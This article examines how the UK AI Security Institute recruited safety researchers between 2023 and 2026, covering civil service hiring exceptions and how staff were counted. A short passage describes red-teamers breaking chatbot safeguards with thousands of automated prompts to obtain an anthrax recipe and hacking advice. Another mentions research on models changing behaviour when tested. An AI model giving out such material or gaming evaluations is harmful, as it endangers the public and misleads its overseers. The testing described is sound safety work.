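# The UK AI Security Institute as a Recruiter of AI Safety Researchers, 2023 to 2026

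## What the Taskforce and the institute are

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation within the British government. Its staff test frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models), often before release, and advise ministers on what these models can do and how they might go wrong. The institute began in 2023 as the Taskforce, a small unit inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In June of that year, DSIT employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI. By mid-2026, the institute said it had more than 100 technical staff, a count that includes research scientists and engineers but excludes policy and operations staff.

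AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Researchers measure dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help a novice make a weapon or break into a computer network. They also develop safeguards that stop a model from answering dangerous requests, and alignment methods, which aim to make a model behave as its developers intend.

### Why a government would want researchers of its own

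The companies that build frontier models do much of this research themselves. In the institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers argued against relying on the companies' reports. At that time, most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies, to no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. The companies also had a financial interest in those results. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) warned in its first progress report of firms "marking their own homework". Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set up the institute, used almost the same words to the New York Times in May 2026, in an article that also ran as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

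This argument alone calls for independent testers, who need not be civil servants. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on testing their systems before release, and the Taskforce signed it up as a partner. But DSIT also wanted its own people because some tests bear on national security, and running them takes very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. The department also held that governments needed to understand AI better before they could make effective policy on it. That point bears most directly on recruitment, since a ministry that buys in all its testing still needs somebody who can judge the quality of the tests.

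In May 2023, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said of AI that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". The Taskforce quoted the remark in its progress report, disagreed with it, and responded with a hiring plan.

### From the Taskforce to the institute

In April 2023, the UK government committed £100 million in start-up funding to a Foundation Model Taskforce. (A foundation model is a general-purpose system trained on a very large body of data, such as the one behind ChatGPT.) The Star traces the institute's origin to a later meeting, held at 10 Downing Street on 24 May, between Sunak and the heads of three AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them telling him that the pace of development had surprised even them. The government's joint statement of that day, *PM meeting with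 leading CEOs in AI* (2023), already refers to the Taskforce and its funding. At the meeting, the companies promised to work closely with the new unit, and within a month they had also committed to give it early or priority access to their models.

The government announced Ian Hogarth as chair of the Taskforce on 18 June 2023. Hogarth was a technology investor who had founded the concert-listings company Songkick and the venture fund Plural, and he had co-written an annual survey of AI since 2018. He was to report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, which was unusual for the head of a new unit. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the model was the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce, whose leaders had delegated authority to make decisions quickly.

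Hogarth was also an early backer of Anthropic, one of the companies whose models his staff would be testing. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools for making them safe, and the government published an outline of the agreement when it announced his appointment. He sold the Anthropic stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it seemed it might soon be worth $900 billion, so the stake could have grown up to 225-fold, less any dilution from later share issues. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," he told the New York Times. He called the decision expensive but said it was the right one.

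The unit's purpose narrowed as it grew. In April 2023 the government spoke of seizing the opportunities of AI as well as making it safe. On 7 September the unit became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in a progress report that day it described its mission as building a research team that could evaluate risks from the most advanced systems. Its advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

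Sunak then hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where he launched the AI Safety Institute as the Taskforce's permanent successor. The United States was setting up an institute too. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, promised that the two would work "in lockstep". According to Markson's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (2023), the institute took over the Taskforce's safety research and testing, while the work on finding uses for AI in public services and building up British AI capability stayed in DSIT as ordinary policy work.

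On 14 February 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and kept the initials, AISI. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, broke up DSIT, the institute's parent department, that same month, as Civil Service World reported in *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet on the reorganisation, the institute "will move to the Cabinet Office", the department that supports the Prime Minister and co-ordinates the rest of government. The paperwork seems to have lagged, as the institute's website still placed it within DSIT at the end of November. By then the Cabinet Office had been issuing the institute's news for two months, beginning with *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham also created a new AI Taskforce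 at the centre of government to drive overall AI strategy. It is a separate body and shares only its name with the 2023 unit.

For all but the last few months of this period, the institute was a directorate of DSIT, meaning an internal division with no legal existence of its own, staffed by civil servants. The Taskforce had the same standing. Its progress report described it as "a start-up inside government" but added in a background note that it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". DSIT's most senior official answered for the Taskforce's spending, the Treasury's usual controls applied, and DSIT's ministers were accountable for it to Parliament.

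### What the staff do

Much of the institute's work is attacking AI models to find weaknesses. When a reporter visited in May 2026, the red team, which plays the attacker, was trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused when they asked directly, so they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually supplied a recipe. The team had recently taken about six hours to break the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and extract hacking advice. Staff report such findings to the company, which tries to fix the fault and comes back to them.

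Other teams measure what models can do without restrictions. One test is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In spring 2026 the staff found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but withheld it from the public because it feared the model's hacking ability. The institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. The staff also test models that anyone can download. In work that the institute featured on its website in autumn 2026, they found that the best of these had the hacking skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

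The AI Security Institute's research is broader than its testing. It covers alignment, the design of safeguards, and control, which means keeping a model in check even if it turns out not to be fully aligned. Some researchers study whether models notice that they are being tested and change their behaviour, which would undermine every other measurement. Others have run large experiments on how far chatbots can shift people's political opinions. The jobs the institute was advertising in October 2026 give a fair idea of the mix. They included a senior software engineer for the chemical and biological team, an engineering lead for the team on human influence, and a leader for work on the risks of AI agents.

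The institute's advice to ministers is less visible, because it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. In a rare public example, on 30 November 2026 it published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. They told Burnham that, on the current course, AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, though they said they were highly uncertain. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham read their conclusion to a parliamentary committee the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he then offered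 the institute's expertise to other countries and promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

### What the institute cannot do

According to its founding paper, the institute "is not a regulator", does not decide the government's rules on AI, and takes no responsibility for companies' decisions to release models. Its staff do not certify any system as safe. If they tell a company that its safeguards have failed, the company can still release the model.

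The institute also cannot require developers to give it access to a model. Pre-deployment testing, which takes place before a model's release, depends on the developer's consent, and in autumn 2026 that consent turned out to depend on the US government too. The White House asked the American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access resumed only after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The institute's scientists were evaluating the latest models again by 12 October, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A month later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, put the lack of statutory powers for model access second in its list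 of ten gaps. Ministers may already have been seeking such powers. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) described a clause that the government had put forward in October for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would give the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems. The bill was not yet law at the end of November.

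It is less clear how much the staff see when the companies do co-operate. The institute advertises "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. These could both be true if the companies explain their safety methods without disclosing how they train their models, but outsiders cannot check.

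### How an ordinary civil servant is hired and paid

The institute has no legal powers, so it depends heavily on the quality of its staff, and it had to find them through a civil service hiring system that wasn't designed for the purpose. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to choose civil servants on merit, through fair and open competition. An independent regulator, the Civil Service Commission, interprets and polices this rule. A department defines a post, fixes its grade and advertises it to the public. Candidates submit written evidence against published criteria. A panel scores them, interviews the best and ranks them, and the job goes to whoever comes top. Security vetting follows, and the whole process can easily take several months. The law allows departments to skip the competition in limited cases, known as appointments by exception, normally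 for a fixed term.

Civil service pay depends on the grade of the post and hardly at all on what the person is worth to another employer. The grades run from administrative assistant through executive officer to Grades 7 and 6, which are for experienced managers and specialists. Above them is the Senior Civil Service, made up of deputy directors (Pay Band 1), directors (Pay Band 2) and directors general (Pay Band 3). Each grade has a minimum and a maximum salary. Departments set the ranges for the lower grades within limits that the centre of government issues each year, and the government itself sets the ranges for the senior grades. Newcomers usually start at or near the minimum. Moving up within a range is slow, so the dependable way to a higher salary is promotion, which tends to mean managing more people. This system suits career officials much better than it suits a young machine-learning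 researcher who doesn't manage anyone, doesn't want to, and has an offer from an AI company that expires within days.

Even so, Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government on lower salaries than the private sector pays. That raises the questions of how the government recruited those researchers, how much it spent, and what exceptions it made to the rules just described. It is harder to establish what changed as a result. Having more than 100 technical staff in one building is impressive, but it does not show whether officials elsewhere in Whitehall, the central departments of government, understand AI any better than they did in June 2023, or whether London's other employers of safety researchers gained or lost when the state began to compete with them.

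## How the first researchers were hired, 2023 to 2024

Nitarshan Rajkumar was the only researcher at DSIT with experience of frontier AI in June 2023, and he had three years of it. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*, he had been a software engineer at start-ups in San Francisco and an AI researcher at Mila, Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montréal. Michelle Donelan, then the Technology Secretary, recruited him as an adviser, and he paused his doctorate in April 2023 to join the department, which had roughly 1,500 civil servants.

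Hogarth, who chaired the Taskforce unpaid alongside his job as an investor, started by asking on Twitter for AI specialists and safety researchers to get in touch. Somebody with no connection to the Taskforce copied the appeal to the Effective Altruism Forum, with a link to a Google form, in a post called *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they will do the most good. Many of its members had worried about AI for years, so some readers of the appeal were already half persuaded. Rajkumar, then DSIT's only frontier researcher, also worked with Hogarth on the first round of hiring in July.

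### Counting years of experience

Hogarth wrote four progress reports between September 2023 and May 2024, in the style of the updates start-ups send investors. In the first three, he measured the research team by its combined years of experience in frontier AI.

| Date | Combined years of experience | Technical researchers | Partner organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 | no figure |
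| September 2023 | over 50 | 10 | 6 |
| End of October 2023 | 150 | no figure | 11 |
| January to February 2024 | 168 | 23 | over 20 |
| May 2024 | no figure | over 30 | no figure |

The Frontier AI Taskforce published the totals for 2023 in its first two reports. The count of ten researchers comes from Hogarth's answer to a House of Lords committee on 12 September, recorded in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) gives the figures for the following winter, and the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) gives the last headcount.

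Total years of experience is a sensible measure for a ministry starting from almost nothing. In a plain headcount, a new graduate counts the same as the former head of a company's safety team, though only the latter is likely to know how to design a good test. But a part-time hire can raise the total far more than it raises the team's working hours. If a team of ten full-time researchers with five years' experience each hires a professor with 20 years' experience for one day a week, the total rises from 50 years to 70, an increase of 40 per cent, while working hours rise by 2 per cent. Hiring four more full-time researchers with five years each would add the same 20 years but increase the hours by 40 per cent. Hogarth did not explain whether he discounted part-timers, and two of his best-known early recruits were academics who kept their university posts.

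The total also grows when nobody joins, because each person who stays for a year adds a year. And it depends on what counts as relevant experience. In February 2024, Hogarth credited Geoffrey Irving, his most senior recruit, with eight years in machine learning. Later that year, in *Why I joined AISI*, Irving put his experience in AI and machine learning at ten years. Both figures may be defensible, but a two-year difference for one person is large compared with the 18 years the whole team gained between November and January.

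In October 2023, Hogarth reported that the Taskforce had tripled the capacity of its research team in seven weeks. He was measuring capacity by the team's combined years of experience, which had risen from about 50 in September to 150. Ten people had shared the 50 years, so at the same average, 150 years would require 30 people, but the institute reported only 23 three months later. Either the autumn recruits were much more experienced than the summer ones, or the total included people who were not full members of staff.

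It is also unclear what the figure of 23 counts. Hogarth seems to have meant the whole technical team, which he wanted to expand to between 50 and 60 by the end of 2024. The AI Security Institute's *Third progress report*, a summary on its website, instead gives 23 as the number of new researchers since October. Hogarth's version is more plausible, because 23 newcomers would surely have brought more than 18 years of experience between them. The team's total experience could have risen by so little only if many experienced people had left at the same time.

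In September 2023 Hogarth planned to expand the team by another order of magnitude, to about 500 years of combined research experience. The highest total he reported was 168 years, and in May 2024 he gave no total. By then headcount was probably a better guide, since the institute had started testing models and needed people to do the work. It was adding about two researchers a month, but needed closer to three a month to meet its target for the end of the year.

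Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge who appeared beside Hogarth at the Lords hearing, told the peers that talk of a lack of expertise in government made him "a little annoyed", since he had been working with government for seven years. The positions he cited were on advisory bodies, though, and Hogarth was counting only DSIT employees. That count also left out the intelligence agencies and the data scientists at 10 Downing Street. "One researcher" is therefore a fair description of how many people DSIT could have asked to test a frontier model themselves, but it understates how much the British state knew about AI.

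### Academics and partners before the summit

The Taskforce needed something to show at the Bletchley Park summit, eight weeks after its first progress report. Few senior researchers at AI companies could resign, pass security vetting and produce results in that time. Academics were easier to recruit because they could keep their jobs. Yarin Gal, who ran a machine-learning group at Oxford, agreed to become research director while remaining an associate professor. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge who worked on deep learning and alignment, helped the Taskforce plan its research before the summit.

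Other early recruits had worked at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and AI safety organisations such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Herbie Bradley, a doctoral student at Cambridge, joined that summer. He has since described his work as helping to build the team, advising on policy, helping to organise the summit and researching how to evaluate models.

The Taskforce got much of its remaining expertise from other organisations. Heidy Khlaaf led the work for the Taskforce at Trail of Bits, an American cybersecurity firm. She had previously led the safety evaluation of Codex, a code-writing model, at OpenAI. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, came on secondment to develop tests of AI's effects on society. ARC Evals contributed its experience of testing whether a model could copy itself and adapt without human help. The Taskforce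 also partnered with RAND, a large American research organisation, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety.

By the end of October, Advai, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific, Apollo Research and OpenMined had also joined as partners. Apollo studied whether models might deceive the people in charge of them. Very few researchers had done practical work on this. OpenMined built software that gives outside researchers controlled access to models and data.

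These arrangements let a team of perhaps 20 people prepare demonstrations for the summit on four broad subjects: misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The government wanted its own researchers so that it would not have to rely on outsiders' judgement, but under these arrangements it still relied on outsiders, though not on companies with a frontier model to sell.

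The institute first used partners as a substitute for staff, but it kept adding them as its own staff arrived, and they became a permanent part of how it worked. By February 2024 it had doubled their number to over 20, adding Fuzzy Labs, Pattern Labs and FutureHouse to help build its tests. By then Hogarth wanted the institute to serve as a hub for safety research in companies and universities.

The government was recruiting from a small, closely connected field. The Taskforce partnered with Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, where some of its staff had previously worked. Paul Christiano, who sat on the advisory board, had co-founded the organisation that ran ARC Evals. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023), published two days before the summit, highlighted links with the technology industry. Google had given Mila, the institute of board member Yoshua Bengio, $4.5 million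 over three years from 2016, $4 million over three years from 2020 and $1.5 million in 2022.

The Frontier AI Taskforce probably could not have avoided such connections altogether, because so few people had done this kind of work. But Hogarth had justified the Taskforce by the need for a neutral third party, so the connections mattered more than they would in an ordinary research unit. The Taskforce promised to apply DSIT's usual conflict-of-interest policy to every appointment, along with the standard civil service rules on the jobs officials may take after they leave.

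### Ollie Ilott and the backing of No. 10

Hogarth knew how to recruit for a start-up but was new to government. The Taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, knew the civil service well. He came from 10 Downing Street, where he had led the Prime Minister's domestic private office, the officials who handle the Prime Minister's day-to-day business within the UK. Before that, he had run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year of the pandemic. Hogarth said Ilott was known across government for recruiting and shaping good teams, and compared his energy to that of General Groves, the army engineer who directed the Manhattan Project.

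Other officials had also set up units in a hurry. Nate Burnikell, the Taskforce's head of safety, had worked on the COVID-19 response for No. 10 and the Cabinet Office. He had also worked on the scheme that placed Ukrainian refugees in British homes, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. Hogarth wrote that building the team of civil servants had been as important as building the technical one, although his headline figure left the civil servants out.

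Rishi Sunak also helped more directly. He released Ilott from his own office, and No. 10's data science team helped provide the researchers with computing power. He had also raised access to models with the companies himself. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he surprised the three chief executives at their Downing Street meeting by turning from the economic opportunities of AI to its risks, then got each of them to agree to testing before release. The details took much longer to settle, but the Taskforce could tell candidates that the Prime Minister had personally secured the promise.

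In CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*, Bradley attributed the institute's success to early political will, freedom to operate, funding and top talent. That is an insider's judgement, but it fits the order of events, since the political will and the £100 million were in place before almost any of the researchers. Hogarth has been less forthcoming about which obstacles No. 10 cleared away, inviting readers in May 2024 to "speculate on the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome". Some difficulties remained. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) reports that the institute had to ask for help with hiring during 2024.

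### Senior people from the companies

Jade Leung was the first prominent recruit from a frontier AI company. In October 2023 she left OpenAI, where she had led work on the governance of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. She specialised in regulation, international agreements and the safety procedures companies should follow with a new generation of models. By May 2024 she was the institute's chief technology officer, responsible for designing its tests.

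The Taskforce announced Rumman Chowdhury's arrival on the same day as Leung's. She ran Humane Intelligence, which had helped to stage a large public exercise in attacking chatbots that summer, and she had earlier led a team at Twitter on ethics and accountability in machine learning. Her appointment partly answered a complaint from the Lords hearing seven weeks earlier. Baroness Harding had pointed out that the advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and she worried that Hogarth was building a team from a single discipline. Hogarth had asked for patience and said he was putting national security risks first.

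Geoffrey Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and was best known for "debate", a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can spot the flaws in their answers. In July 2023 a potential recruit told Hogarth and Rajkumar that they might get some good people but perhaps never "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Hogarth announced in February 2024 that they had hired Irving. On the same day he named Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, as a research director to lead work on AI's effects on society. Summerfield had collaborated with DeepMind since it was a small start-up.

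In the February report, Hogarth used these names to attract more people, telling any researcher who would love to work with "Chris, Geoffrey, Jade and Yarin" to apply. He listed vacancies for a head of engineering, senior research scientists and team leaders. The institute had been advertising more than 20 roles since January, according to *Jobs at the AI Safety Institute*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The previous autumn, Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* had reported only two new adverts, for a senior research engineer and a senior software engineer.

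The well-known hires seem likely to have attracted others, since researchers care a great deal about whom they will work with and learn from, but the evidence is thin. The technical team grew from 23 to just over 30 between February and May 2024, and most of the new hires had probably been in discussions with the institute before Irving started. He left DeepMind in December and did not begin work at the institute until April, as he explains in *Reflections on AISI* (2026). The institute had announced him as research director two months before he started, so it could already use his name in recruiting.

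### Why people said yes, and why others said no

Hogarth gave two rather different accounts of how hard it was to recruit. In an interview for TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023), he said that a community of researchers had been waiting for a chance to do this kind of public service, and that lower salaries had not put many off. Within a week he told the Lords that hiring was "a real challenge", because the private sector was offering candidates ten times as much to stay. By the end of October he called hiring the hardest problem the Taskforce had faced.

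He may have made things sound better than they were because he was speaking to a magazine. Both accounts may also have been true, but of different people. Researchers who had been waiting for such a job may have come quickly, leaving the Taskforce to persuade people who had not been waiting.

Hogarth thought pay was only part of the difficulty, because researchers also wanted the prestige of the leading companies and the chance to learn from the people there. The Taskforce said it could not match the money but could "compete on mission", as the first team in a G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier models. After a trip to the San Francisco area, Hogarth wrote that some AI researchers in the industry had been privately urging their friends to join, and that others had used up goodwill with their own bosses by promoting the Taskforce's work.

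Leung's reasons for joining were close to the official pitch. Perrigo (2024) reported in *Jade Leung* that she took a large pay cut to leave OpenAI and thought it worthwhile because she could help shape how society governs AI. She argued that a body representing the public should make the important decisions, and that it had to be outside the companies developing the models.

Irving's reasons for joining were more personal than Leung's. He thought safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI itself, so governments would need to help the companies co-ordinate, and hardly any senior technical people were working on that. He asked many people for advice, and all but one told him the institute was the better choice. Although he often accepted the argument that the benefits of doing safety research inside a company outweighed the risks, he was uneasy from day to day because such research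 can speed up AI development as well as make it safer.

He still wasn't sure there would be enough for him to do. The institute's technical work at the time was mostly testing models for dangerous capabilities, and at a meeting before he accepted, he asked what he would work on if other people were already doing that. Somebody asked him what he thought, so he wrote a long list of topics on the whiteboard and concluded that there was plenty to do.

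Irving had believed that joining the government meant giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, because the best research needed an AI company's scale and access to models. In 2026 he called that "a bad take" and blamed it partly on groupthink within the companies. If someone who accepted the job believed this, others who turned it down probably did too, and a higher salary would not have changed their minds. This is a guess, because the detailed accounts come from people who accepted, and the reasons for refusing come mainly from Hogarth, who was trying to recruit them.

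### The first departures

Krueger left after about six months to return to academic work and to advocacy on AI safety. Hogarth announced this in February 2024, in the report that introduced Irving and Summerfield. He also announced that Chowdhury, whom he described as a research director appointed in October, would find "other ways of collaborating" with the institute, partly so that she could concentrate on her other projects. There is no sign of a quarrel in either case, but Hogarth was writing as the manager of the team they were leaving. Krueger's role had centred on the summit from the beginning, whereas Chowdhury's departure after about three months looks more like an appointment that did not work out as planned.

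Rajkumar left in August 2024. In UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024), he referred to two years in the civil service, but Hogarth stated that he joined DSIT in April 2023, only 16 months before he left. UKTN's explanation is that he had also advised the department's predecessor. Matt Clifford, Sunak's former representative for the summit, said that few people deserved more credit than Rajkumar for the country's expertise in AI. Bradley left in October 2024.

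By the end of October 2024, at least four of the six researchers described here who had joined in 2023 or earlier had left: Rajkumar, Krueger, Bradley and Chowdhury. Two were doctoral students, one was an academic with a post to return to, and one had her own organisation to run. None had committed to a career in government, and short stays can be expected from people who treat the job as a "tour of duty", a phrase The Star heard from staff in 2026. The civil servants provided more continuity. Ilott remained director until his promotion to a more senior post in DSIT, which Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported. Burnikell led the institute's research and evaluation teams and then became its chief strategy officer, according to his UK government biography.

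## The civil service rules that were relaxed

In 2024, without any change in the law, the Civil Service Commission agreed to help the institute hire faster by making new use of its existing power to waive the usual competition.

### What the law allows

The *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* requires merit, fairness and openness in civil service recruitment, and leaves the Civil Service Commission to define them. Under the Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018*, merit means that the job goes to the best available person, judged against published criteria. Fairness means assessing everybody consistently and without bias, and openness means advertising the job publicly and letting anyone apply. If any of the three is missing, the appointment is unlawful unless the Commission has allowed an exception.

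Section 12 of the Act lets the Civil Service Commission make exceptions for the needs of the civil service or for a government employment scheme, such as one for veterans. The Commission's *Exceptions* restates both grounds. Two of the Commission's ten exceptions could fit an AI researcher. Exception 1 is for temporary appointments, where the need is too urgent or the job too short for a full competition. Exception 4 is for highly specialist skills that the civil service lacks and that a competition is unlikely to find in time. Both allow appointments of up to two years.

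A department can grant either exception itself if both the grade and the salary are below Pay Band 2, the level of a director. It needs the Commission's consent if either is at or above that level, or if it wants to keep somebody for more than two years or appoint the same person by exception twice within 12 months.

The salary test caused the institute the most trouble. *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*, which Owen wrote while she was the Commission's interim chief executive, gives the threshold as £97,000 in 2024. The threshold applies at every grade, so a department must ask permission for a well-paid engineer who manages nobody, just as it must for a director.

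Exceptions are a small but regular part of civil service recruitment. The Civil Service Commission (2025) counted 4,498 in the year to March 2025, about 7 per cent of all appointments. The number had risen sharply during the pandemic, from 5,203 in 2019–20 to 30,181 in 2020–21, according to Civil Service World's *Civil service watchdog reports 600% increase in ‘exceptional’ appointments*.

DSIT was already using exceptions for the institute's junior staff. DSIT's *Response* (2024), an answer to a freedom of information request, covers 4 July to 19 August 2024. Five of its 15 entries are for technical staff at the institute, one at Grade 7 and four at Senior Executive Officer, the grade below. DSIT could normally use exceptions at those grades without anyone else's approval.

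### The class approval pilot

The people the institute most wanted cost more to hire and had other offers. The Civil Service Commission said they were used to starting work about a week after applying. It gave no source for that figure, which cannot be true of everyone, since Irving started about four months after leaving Google DeepMind. But if a company makes an offer within a week, the candidate may have to accept or refuse it before a civil service panel has met.

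DSIT argued in its business case that the team had to be set up and start work quickly to meet an urgent goal, and that the jobs needed AI and other technical skills it could not find elsewhere in government. A department normally makes such a case for one person at a time. The Commission considers why existing staff could not do the job and why the department could not hold a competition, then approves the request, approves it with conditions such as a shorter term, or rejects it.

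With a class approval, the department makes its case once, for a set number of posts of a certain kind, before it knows who will fill them. The Commission first let the institute hire a small number of people this way in a pilot. It set conditions on the type of role and on the selection process, which included several technical and behavioural interviews. The institute had to report on the people it appointed, and the Commission checked that it met the conditions. Once satisfied, the Commission expanded the pilot and raised the number of exceptions DSIT could use. It later extended the approach to other organisations.

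The Commission called this a novel approach, although since 2018 its rulebook had allowed it to exempt whole "classes of appointment" in exceptional circumstances. It issued ten class approvals in the year to March 2025. One went to the Ministry of Defence, for Australians on loan to Britain's nuclear submarine programme for up to five years.

The relaxed rules probably helped the institute more by speeding up hiring than by allowing appointments the Commission would otherwise have refused. That year the Commission considered 126 requests to appoint somebody by exception at or above Pay Band 2. It approved 114 as submitted and 12 in part, and refused none. If the institute had applied for one person at a time, it would almost certainly have got its researchers approved eventually, though some might have taken other jobs while they waited.

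It is harder to establish how much time the pilot saved. The Commission's account does not give the size of the allowance or how long the hires took, and the Commission began publishing monthly processing times for exception requests only in August 2026 (Civil Service Commission, 2026). Jade Leung credited the arrangement with letting the institute compete for sought-after people. She was in a good position to know, but the institute and the regulator both had an interest in calling their own pilot a success.

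### Fifteen appointments in 2025

Every six months, the Civil Service Commission lists the appointments at or above Pay Band 2 that departments have made under class approvals or under bulk approvals, which cover groups of named people. The list for April to September 2025, *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2*, has 33 entries, 15 of them the institute's. A later list covers October 2025 to March 2026.

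| Kind of work | Job titles | Appointments |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Software engineer (2), engineering lead, engineering manager | 4 |
| Research engineering | Research engineer (2), lead research engineer | 3 |
| Research and data science | Senior research scientist, research lead, data scientist | 3 |
| Heads of research areas | Head of testing, head of alignment | 2 |
| Other specialist posts | Chief information security officer, technical programme manager, technical engagement lead | 3 |

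All 15 of the institute's entries were temporary appointments for 24 months, the longest term that Exception 1 allows. The other 18 entries were secondments, in which an outside employer lends a member of staff. Twelve of those were lawyers lent to the competition regulator for five to eight months. The institute was therefore the only organisation in the list that had used such an approval to hire people rather than borrow them.

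The list puts research engineers in the same pay band as directors, who normally run a large part of a department. A footnote explains that "Pay Band 2" can refer to the person's salary, the grade of the post, or both. The engineers are almost certainly included because of their salaries. The list is good evidence that the institute was paying specialists at senior rates, but it doesn't show that the institute had appointed 15 directors.

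Six of the institute's entries are dated 24 October, more than three weeks after the period ended. Each date is the day the Commission was told of an appointment, and the entries come in batches, with four dated 4 July. The six people had probably been appointed by the end of September and reported late. Counting only the entries dated within the period would leave nine.

Fifteen is also a minimum for the institute's use of exceptions, because the Commission's list omits names withheld for confidentiality and everyone below the threshold, including many junior technical staff. The institute also told applicants in a job advert, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, that it recruited through fair and open competition. The lists therefore cannot show what share of its staff arrived by each route. Across government, the Commission considered 176 requests at or above Pay Band 2 between January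 and November 2025, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends* (2025), so the institute was not the main user of exceptions.

### Whether exceptions weaken merit and openness

Open competition exists partly to stop ministers and officials from giving jobs to their friends. Exceptions to it became a political issue in the summer of 2024, shortly after Labour won the general election. *Appointments row* (Brecknell, 2024) reported that critics alleged cronyism over a handful of senior appointments of people with links to the party. On 30 August, the head of the Commission wrote to every department to announce a review of the exceptions they had recently approved (Stuart, 2024).

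The Civil Service Commission published the results that November in its *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024). Departments had made 550 such appointments in July and August, about half the previous year's rate. The Commission was largely satisfied with how they made these decisions. It found only two breaches of the rules, both minor record-keeping failures at the Foreign Office. Its main criticism was that some departments made appointments for the full two years without explaining why they could not hold a competition sooner. Others justified exceptions by citing their budgets or limits on staff numbers, which are unlikely to be valid reasons.

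This was only partly reassuring, because the Commission relied on what departments told it and did not reconsider any individual appointment. It also acknowledged that most breaches arise when departments extend appointments, which few had yet had time to do. When it audited departments for the year to March 2025, it found 99 serious breaches of the recruitment rules. Common causes included failing to get approval for high salaries or for extensions. The Commission rated DSIT "fair", the second of four grades. The Civil Service Commission's *Appointments by Exception Delegated to Departments* (2026) reports that by March 2026, 52 per cent of organisations had fully carried out the review's recommendations and the rest had done so in part.

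The review did not single out the institute, which hires from a small, closely connected field. That raises a different concern from party patronage. The Commission defines merit as appointing the best available candidate. Several interviews can show that a candidate is good, but not that the candidate is the best available if other qualified people never heard about the job. The institute advertised many posts publicly, but the Commission's list does not record whether these 15 were among them.

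The institute's case also did not match the exception it used. DSIT argued partly from rare skills, which sounds like Exception 4, yet all 15 appointments came under Exception 1, which requires an urgent or short-term need but no special skill. Requests under Exception 1 are far more common. In the year to March 2025 the Commission considered 180 of them, and only five under Exception 4. Both exceptions have the same two-year limit, so the choice probably made little practical difference. But by April 2025 the institute had been a permanent body for 17 months and its need for a head of alignment was not short-term, so Exception 1 could apply only on grounds of urgency. The need was urgent largely because good candidates would not wait.

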